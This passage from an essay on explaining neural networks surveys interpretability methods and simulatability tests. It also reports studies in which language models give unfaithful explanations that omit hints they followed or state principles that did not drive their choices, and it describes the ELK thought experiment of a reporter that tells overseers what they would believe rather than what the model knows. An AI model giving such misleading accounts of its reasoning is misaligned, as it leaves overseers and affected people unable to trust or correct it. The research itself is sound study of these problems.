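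Haiku's method is unusual but easy to describe, because people already have concepts such as "near 92" and "ends in 5". A mechanism is harder to explain if it uses concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the concepts a machine can use and C_H for those a person can understand. Some concepts in C_M but not in C_H are merely unfamiliar, and a person could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to the machine's calculation and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms.

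Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has learned explanatory knowledge, as long as the intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak version holds that people can understand most of what is important. They offer no arguments for either version, but think the weak one must be true for research into networks' mechanisms to succeed. They also leave the complexity class undefined, which makes the conjecture difficult to refute, because a supporter could assign any incomprehensible network to a higher class.

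Perhaps a person with enough time, notes and tools can follow any explanation. One reason to think so is an analogy with computers, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Even if people can follow any explanation in principle, that may be little help to someone who needs an answer soon.

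Another reason comes from applying Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "no miracles" argument to the networks themselves. A network could hardly predict new cases so well if its internal states did not correspond to real things in the world, and people can study those things too. But even an accurate concept can be very hard for people to learn.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a third reason. Deep networks efficiently represent functions built from simpler ones that each depend on only a few inputs, so a person might be able to understand a network one part at a time. The paper adopts the weak principle only as a "pragmatic hope", and its formal results don't depend on it.

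Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, are more doubtful that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. They note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about such cases. They also expect the gap to widen once machines outperform people, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what those machines do. They argue that people will have to learn new concepts, but not that people will be unable to learn them.

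In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied an 18-layer network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They trained probes to tell from the network's internal states whether a position illustrated one of six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the positions illustrated the concept.

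Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers drift towards "alien representations". But their probes tested only for concepts that people already have, so they cannot show whether a person could learn whatever replaced them. The later layers also have to produce a move, and may discard information about the position that is no longer needed. The result makes it less likely that familiar chess terms can explain the network's moves, but it is weak evidence that the network uses concepts people cannot learn.

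Nobody has settled the conjecture, but an explainer can still deal with an unfamiliar concept in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

### Translating into the nearest human concept

The most obvious option is to translate the mechanism into the closest word people have. The translation is easy to produce and understand, but like a surrogate, it is wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which. Suppose a lender's network relies on an internal quantity that is nearly always high for people with irregular incomes, and the lender translates it as "irregular income". If the quantity is also high for Anna, who has a steady salary, the lender would be giving her a false reason.

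Researchers have begun to automate such translations. One method, Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, uses two models. The first describes an internal state of the system under study in words, and the second tries to rebuild that state from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt state is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about that state.

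However, Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that these descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the network researchers examine. Dubach therefore recommends checking even a recurring theme independently before treating it as a finding.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related method, which trains a model to answer questions about another model's internal states, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive sentiment. The answers don't indicate how confident the reader should be in them. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate this confidence, using models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This works for a secret word, but people can't list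 a concept they have no word for.

### Coining a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer to give the machine's concept its own name. Researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest writing "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the concept probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They accept that a long description in ordinary words might also work, but compare this to describing a house every time one wanted to mention it. They add that people can combine a short word with others, as in "houseboat". A useful word must also be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing.

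However, a name alone explains nothing. A lender who told Anna that her "income_M" was too low would avoid falsely suggesting that the network used income in the ordinary sense, but she would not know what "income_M" meant. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

One way to find out what a new word means to a model is to ask the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They trained each word on examples of a particular kind of answer, such as flattering or deliberately wrong ones, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Then they asked the model to describe each word, replaced the word with that description in a prompt, and checked whether the answers changed in the same way.

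Each result's score measures how far it moved the model from its usual answers (0%) towards the training examples (100%). Across seven words, the words themselves averaged 92% and the model's longer descriptions averaged 83%. The descriptions varied in quality, and the one for a word that made the model use "like" very often scored only 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself.

A description can also pass this test even if no person would understand it. One of the new words made the model answer in a single sentence, and when the researchers asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. So "lack" seems to mean something like "brief" to both models, but not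 to people. A description that lets another model rebuild an internal state may therefore be uninformative to a human reader.

People had chosen most of the concepts in these experiments and could already name them, so the experiments are better evidence that a model can learn a new word than that a person can.

### Teaching the concept

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched its internal states for patterns that might represent concepts, and kept only those that helped to train another chess program and contained information missing from human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

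Four grandmasters, who had all won some kind of world championship, first solved puzzles without help, then studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
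| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, which is some evidence for explanatory optimism, because the researchers had selected concepts that human games did not seem to contain. But the numbers are very small, and the fourth player's gain equals one extra puzzle in 16. The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may come from practice, or from learning that unusual moves tended to be right. The researchers had also filtered out any concept that another program could not learn, and human players might have found those concepts harder too.

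The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition of the concept, so they might be able to find AlphaZero's move but not say why it is good. Teaching also requires a lot of expertise from the learner. It took some of the best players in the world to learn these concepts, and a patient or loan applicant cannot spend years becoming an expert before hearing why a system reached its decision. Teaching makes more sense for people who work with a system regularly, who could then explain its decisions to others.

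### Explaining by function, or not at all

An explainer can also say what part of a mechanism is for without saying how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is that the heart exists to pump blood, which leaves out the valves and muscles. Similarly, one could say that certain features in Haiku determine the last digit of a sum. This can be true even if nobody knows how the features do it, and it is enough for many readers. But it gives little idea of when the mechanism will fail, because two mechanisms with the same function can fail on different inputs.

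The same description can also cover a whole system, as when someone says a network predicts the shape of proteins. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train networks to predict it. People might then know nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

If the function of the relevant part is unknown, the explainer can say that no explanation is available. The reader must then rely on other evidence, such as how often the system has been right before. This can be reasonable for a weather forecast, but it does not tell Anna what to change or whether the lender treated her fairly. Still, she is better off knowing that there is no explanation than acting on an invented one. A lender that has to admit it cannot explain its decisions may also choose a simpler model.

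### Translating what a model knows, or guessing what a person would think

All of these options assume that whoever writes the description is trying to describe the mechanism. A trained model may have learned to do something else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, writing for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, set out this problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal states. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Two very different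 reporters could result:

- A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal states into human terms. The predictor might, for example, record what is at every point in space. The translator finds the diamond among these points and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
- A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that.

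If a thief has convincingly tampered with the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

Ordinary training cannot easily distinguish the translator from the simulator. The developers have to train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer, and both reporters give that answer, so they receive identical scores. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

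Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. These labels would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows. The developers could use other AI systems to extend human knowledge, but the predictor might still rely on something people had not discovered.

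Changing the training reward has similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

These are arguments about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues argue that developers could not tell from the training scores whether they had a translator or a simulator. They do not claim that training would produce a simulator, and they think it plausible that a network would more naturally learn to translate. Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 shows that the concern is realistic. A person who had added 36 and 59 would probably say the same, and Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to say it by imitating people.

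The automatic translators have a similar weakness. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an objection called "text inversion", in which a translator may rewrite the text the other model is reading without using that model's internal states. The researchers tested their translators on models that hint at a secret word but never say it. Three such models, built from the same original, receive the same message from the user. If a translator recovers a different word from each model's internal states while the model reads that message, it cannot be getting the words from the text.

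*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in its conversations, so the oracles probably don't always just rewrite the text. But the paper also warns that a translation can reflect the translating model's own processing instead of that of the model it is supposed to describe. And researchers could recognise the right answer in these tests only because they had chosen the secret themselves. They cannot choose a concept that nobody has, so they could not check for one in this way.

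### When a translation is still correct

A translation into human terms can be correct even if the human concept differs from the machine's, provided it shows where the human concept stops fitting. The lender could tell Anna that the quantity usually reflects an irregular income, but that hers is high although her salary is steady. This explanation is less satisfying than a one-word reason, but it is true and gives her grounds to ask for a review. Confidence measures like those Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested could help an explainer find the doubtful cases, although a translator can be confident and wrong.

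The translation must also hold up when tested by intervention in the cases it is meant to cover. Dubach reports that Anthropic's researchers tested specific examples by editing the decoded text, and that these edits changed what the model wrote. This supports the translations in those examples, but not every description the method produces.

Interventions can also show where an explanation stops fitting well. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly before the answer changed. They suggest that these features fit the mechanism less naturally. "Haiku identifies the state and then names its capital" may therefore be a good translation of the mechanism for US states and a rougher one for other places.

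The account of Haiku's addition passed one such test outside ordinary sums. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when Haiku processed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This supports the claim that the features determine the last digit, even in a text that contains no sum.

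The answer 1998 does not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and the schoolbook method would give the same answer. The evidence against carrying is that the traced features include a separate estimate of the total. A stronger test would be to go back to 36 + 59 and insert the features for adding 3 and 1, which produce no carry. Haiku should answer 84 if it carries, because the tens would add up to only 8, and 94 if it combines a last digit with an estimate near 92.

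## Testing what a reader can predict from the explanation

Inserting features into Haiku's internal states takes special tools, a lot of time and access to the network. Most people who have to judge an explanation have none of these, but they can still test its implications, which only requires being able to run the system again. If an explanation correctly states why a system made a decision, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the system will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property simulatability.

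*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to explanations that language models write in ordinary words. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. GPT-4 similarly said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. On a set of yes/no questions, people's predictions based on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' answers about 80% of the time.

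That figure is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations. A reader who assumes GPT-4 usually gets such questions right could predict its answers fairly well by giving their own.

### Measuring the gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

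- Ask a model a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
- Choose a similar question, such as one about an older patient with the same symptoms.
- Show a predictor (here another language model) the first question, the answer and the second question, and have it predict the model's answer to the second.
- Have the predictor try again with the explanation.
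- Ask the original model the second question and check both predictions.

Over many questions this gives two accuracies, which they combine into a score:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations reduced the total number of errors by 30%, but they may also have caused some new ones, for example by correcting 12 predictions in every 100 and spoiling 3. A gain of 1 means that predictions became perfect, and a negative gain means that they got worse. Dividing by the original error rate accounts for how much room the predictors had to improve. If they had started at 90%, the same 9-point increase would be a gain of 0.90.

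Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered three medical conditions, employees who might leave their jobs, people's incomes, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except for the dilemmas, each pair came from two records in the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Earlier researchers had edited questions automatically, which can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

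Every model's explanations improved predictions when averaged over five predictors. The gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%. The gains also depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models' answers are partly random. Even a predictor that knew the largest Qwen 3 model's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 78%.

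An explanation's simulatability score also depends on which reader makes the predictions. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

### How much of the gain concerns the system

An explanation can improve predictions without containing anything specific to the system. It may only point out which facts in the question matter, which would help someone predict the answer of any sensible model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved predictions more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones.

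One pair of questions shows where the difference comes from. In the first, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a low-paid employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave most weight to her tenure of at most two years, and Sonnet to her low salary for someone of her age and education. The second question was about an employee who had been there for three to five years and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave, as their explanations had suggested. When the researchers swapped the explanations, all five predictors got both answers wrong.

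Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations consistently helped more than explanations from other models, but the latter still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from information that is not specific to the model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with three small models that answered questions about short passages. When a predictor read Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning about one question, it predicted Llama's exact answer to another question on the same passage 24.0 percentage points more often. The same reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern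 Medicine. This is a fact about the passage rather than the model, but it helped the predictor realise that the model would not give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine.

A predictor may also make little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases, half of which the classifiers got wrong. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the names of the categories matched more than 70% of the outputs. Always giving the correct category would have matched 50%, so the predictors must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

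Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with neutral labels so that predictors could not just classify the text themselves. Predictors scored best with a fake explanation that revealed which label stood for which category but contained no information about how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend that such tests include a fake explanation of this kind and more cases that the system gets wrong. Mayne and colleagues' procedure is less prone to these problems because it subtracts what the predictor can do without the explanation and tests the predictor on a different case from the one explained.

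### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some make them worse. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The explanations did not cause all of these errors, because the predictors would have got some of the pairs wrong anyway.

The clearest example is a dilemma about a self-driving car that is carrying four men when its brakes fail. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same professions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. GPT-5.2's explanation was that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people, and Claude's was that a car should not take active measures to harm anyone. A reader who believed either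 explanation would expect the same choice whoever was in the car. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve.

In both versions the men died and the women survived, so "spare the women" fits these answers better than the principles the models stated. One pair is too little to establish that as a general rule, especially as each model answered each version only once, but it is good evidence that the stated principles did not determine the choice.

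An explanation can also mislead by omission, as the loan surrogate did when it left out Anna's postcode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It did not mention race or marital status, yet it predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Both features changed at once, so we can't tell from this pair which one mattered. The omission was also not typical of the income questions, where misleading explanations became more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

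### People gain confidence more than accuracy

All of these predictors were language models, but the explanations are meant for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both language models and people. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, first without seeing its explanation of a related answer and then after seeing it.

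| Predictor | Change in accuracy after reading explanations |
|---|---|
| 28 people | from 61.4% to 63.4% |
| Weaker language model | up by about 30 percentage points |
| Stronger language model | up by about 15 percentage points |

The people's normalized gain was about 5%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and some of that may be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seeing the question a second time may explain part of this increase, but it is still worrying that people became much more confident while hardly becoming more accurate.

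The figures for the language models are not directly comparable, because they cover more questions and also include explanations from other models. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An overseer therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps a model will help Anna.

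The volunteers also wrote how they had reached their predictions. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. For example, one reasoned that because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

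Asking people whether an explanation is convincing can't replace this test. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for factual accuracy and logic, and the ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (0.01 to 0.02, where 1 is perfect correlation).

### Choosing which variations to try

Hong and Roth's volunteers gained 6 percentage points on questions that added background facts to the original, but lost 2 points on variations written by GPT-3.5. The explanations were the same, so whether an explanation appears to help can depend on which variations are used.

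The loan surrogate approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 20, and ignores postcodes. Suppose a reader knows only that the lender refused Anna, and expects it to refuse anyone similar. An overseer then gives the reader the surrogate and tests the surrogate in one of two ways, using four applicants who each have a debt of 12.

| Test applicants | Lender's decisions | Correct without the surrogate | Correct with it | Normalized gain |
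|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode flagged; incomes 42, 43, 44 and 46 | two refused, two approved | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1 |
| Postcode not flagged; incomes 40, 41, 42 and 43 | all approved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | (0 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0 |

In the first test, the reader correctly predicts that the lender will approve Carla, who has an income of 44. In the second, the reader wrongly predicts that the lender will refuse Ben, who has an income of 40. An overseer who never changed the postcode would give a perfect score to an explanation that leaves out the reason the lender refused Anna.

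Taking variations from real records, as Mayne and colleagues do, partly solves the problem, because nobody has to suspect the postcode in advance. But a random sample may contain few cases that expose the fault. The surrogate was wrong about only five of the 100 applicants considered earlier, so its average score could still be high. It seems best to combine a random sample with variations chosen to change whatever the explanation leaves out.

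The variations should also be neither too close to the original nor too far from it. Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination, such as Anna's postcode and debt. Distant variations start to test the system's other assumptions. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting that answer requires knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which was irrelevant to explaining the first answer. In Mayne and colleagues' own tests, the gain shrank as they allowed more features to differ.

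Good results with one kind of variation may not carry over to another. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would help a predictor. Scores rose by about 35 points when the variation removed a planted hint, but by only about 2 points, on a different measure, for more general variations. Training on one kind did not improve results on the other.

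*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an even less favourable result. Five predictors, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the explanations of two Qwen models than without them. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. If so, the gains of 11% to 37% may not extend far beyond short profiles with a few listed features.

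### Whether good prediction shows faithfulness

Researchers disagree about what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. Hong and Roth treat it as a measure of usefulness and point out that an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer.

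False accounts can predict well. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce human multiplication, though most people do not multiply that way. Haiku's schoolbook account of addition has the same weakness. It predicts the right answer to every sum, so only Haiku's mistakes could count against it.

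A true account can also be too hard to use, as a list of weights is, or too short to be useful. In their study of passages, Hong and Roth used one scoring method to find either the sentence or the word that most influenced an answer. Naming the sentence improved exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the word changed them by about one point at most. The word may well have influenced the answer, but it gave the predictor too little information.

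Good prediction is therefore valuable in itself. It is also evidence that an explanation is faithful, but the strength of that evidence depends on the cases tested. Correct predictions are evidence only against explanations that would have predicted something different. The surrogate's perfect score in the first loan test is no evidence against the lender's real rule, which makes the same four predictions. An overseer who can think of a rival explanation should look for cases where the two explanations disagree, as the surrogate and the real rule do about Ben.

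Some rival explanations predict the same decision for every input. No choice of applicants could show whether the lender's program calculates a score or a required income, so the test can support only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

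## Testing explanations that a system writes about itself

When asked why it did something, a language model usually gives a fluent, relevant and confident reply, but these qualities are not evidence that the reply is true, as Haiku's schoolbook account of how it adds showed. Testing what a reader can predict from the reply catches only some false accounts. A more direct test is to change something whose influence the experimenter can measure, then check whether the system's account matches the measurement.

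### Reasons that people invent

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the processes behind their judgments, and instead infer a likely reason from general beliefs about how people decide.

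Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this kind of evidence compares individual reports with an effect measured across a group. It can't show that any particular shopper was wrong, since some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. The choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues (2005) avoid this problem. The researchers showed people two faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for a reason. At most 26% noticed the swap. Many of the others gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Šekrst and Geld report that a later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices.

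But people do not invent everything they report about themselves. Šekrst and Geld also describe a 2021 study in which both internal evidence about the decision and misleading feedback influenced people's reports. The feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between people reporting what they were paying attention to during a task, which they can often do reliably, and explaining why they reached a decision, which requires further inference.

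Johansson and colleagues could detect the false explanations only because they had their own record of each choice. Someone studying a language model can do better by giving it the same question again with one thing changed. Smith and Miller's objection is then much weaker, although the experimenter may need several runs to rule out chance.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention a known influence on their answers. They added a bias to multiple-choice questions, for instance by making "A" the correct answer to every example in the prompt, or by having the user suggest an answer. The models often followed the bias to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the bias and gave other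 grounds for the answer instead.

These were early models, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this made their written reasoning more accurate about what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

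*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on open-weight reasoning models. The rate of acknowledgement varied by 50 percentage points, depending on the model family, the training and the type of hint. The researchers had expected hints about a grader to be among the least acknowledged, but models acknowledged them 77.7% of the time, and hints that involved unethical information 79.4% of the time. These rates are much higher than those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, but because the models were different, the comparison doesn't establish that the problem is shrinking. A model that mentions one kind of hint may also still fail to mention another that it used.

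Hint tests are persuasive because the experimenter knows that the hint made the difference, but they cover only influences that somebody thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* looked for unplanted causes by having an AI agent edit ordinary prompts and count how often a surprising behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to a range that the arithmetic did not support.

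The same researchers then trained models on thousands of such experiments, asking each model whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. The trained models became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answers, although the training had not targeted hints. This improvement may not involve self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for models' own explanations, so the question is still open. Either way, an overseer can't assume that a model knows why it answered as it did.

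### Supplying the fact that was missing

A planted hint tests whether an explanation leaves something out, but the reasons an explanation does give need a different test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, based one on the fact that models often reject an option because it lacks something. If the lack was the reason, supplying the missing fact should make the model more likely to choose that option.

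In one case, Llama-3.1-8B read short profiles of six films and answered a question about which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave the reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added to that profile a sentence giving a date of death, taken from another film's profile. The sentence was false for this director, but the stated reason concerned only what the profile contained. Llama then chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

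A single switch like this could mean only that any new sentence draws the model's attention. Rastogi therefore ran every question in five ways:

- with no change, to check that the model repeated its choice (it always did)
- with the missing fact added to the rejected option
- with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added to the rejected option
- with the missing fact added to a third option that the model had not mentioned
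- with the irrelevant sentence added to that third option.

In the film example, only the missing fact at the rejected option changed the choice. The table gives overall results for the same three models with four and six options. Each pair of numbers shows how many questions had only the first edit move the model to the edited option, then how many had only the second edit do so. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

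| Comparison | Four options (about 380 questions) | Six options (about 550 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the third option | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or the third option | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
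| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the third option | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The first row is the best evidence that the stated reasons affected the choice. With four options, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, and this held when Rastogi left out any one of the models. But the difference was 18 questions in about 380. With six options it was not significant, and three further models showed no significant effect of any kind. The six-option result in the second row depends on one model.

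In the most reliable result, which used six options, the model chose the option containing an added irrelevant sentence much more often when Rastogi put that sentence in the rejected option than when it went in the third one. Consistency with the model's earlier complaint cannot explain the difference, because the model saw each version as a fresh question. The rejected option may have needed a smaller disturbance to reach first place, since it was usually the runner-up and started with about twice the third option's probability. Rastogi tried to check this with options that started closer together in probability, but almost all the suitable questions came from one model and the result was inconclusive. An experimenter who had supplied only the missing fact, without the controls, would have mistaken some of this effect for proof that the stated reason was genuine.

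Another reason for caution is that the added facts read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the effect in the first row was no longer significant. An early version of the software that read the models' answers also mistook the option a model had just rejected for its choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. That version would have produced six significant results instead of four.

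If a choice stays the same after the stated problem is fixed, that doesn't prove the stated reason was false either. Clearing the flag on Dan's postcode would not have got him a loan, although the flag had lowered his score. Similarly, a missing date may have counted against a film even if the model still picks another film once the date is added. But some complaints can be shown to be false just by reading the profile. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

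### Turning an internal state into text

These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while natural language autoencoders put its internal states into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the state at one layer and one token in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original state from these paragraphs alone. The verbalizer receives a higher reward the closer this estimate is to the original.

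The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance it recovers:

Score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the average state)

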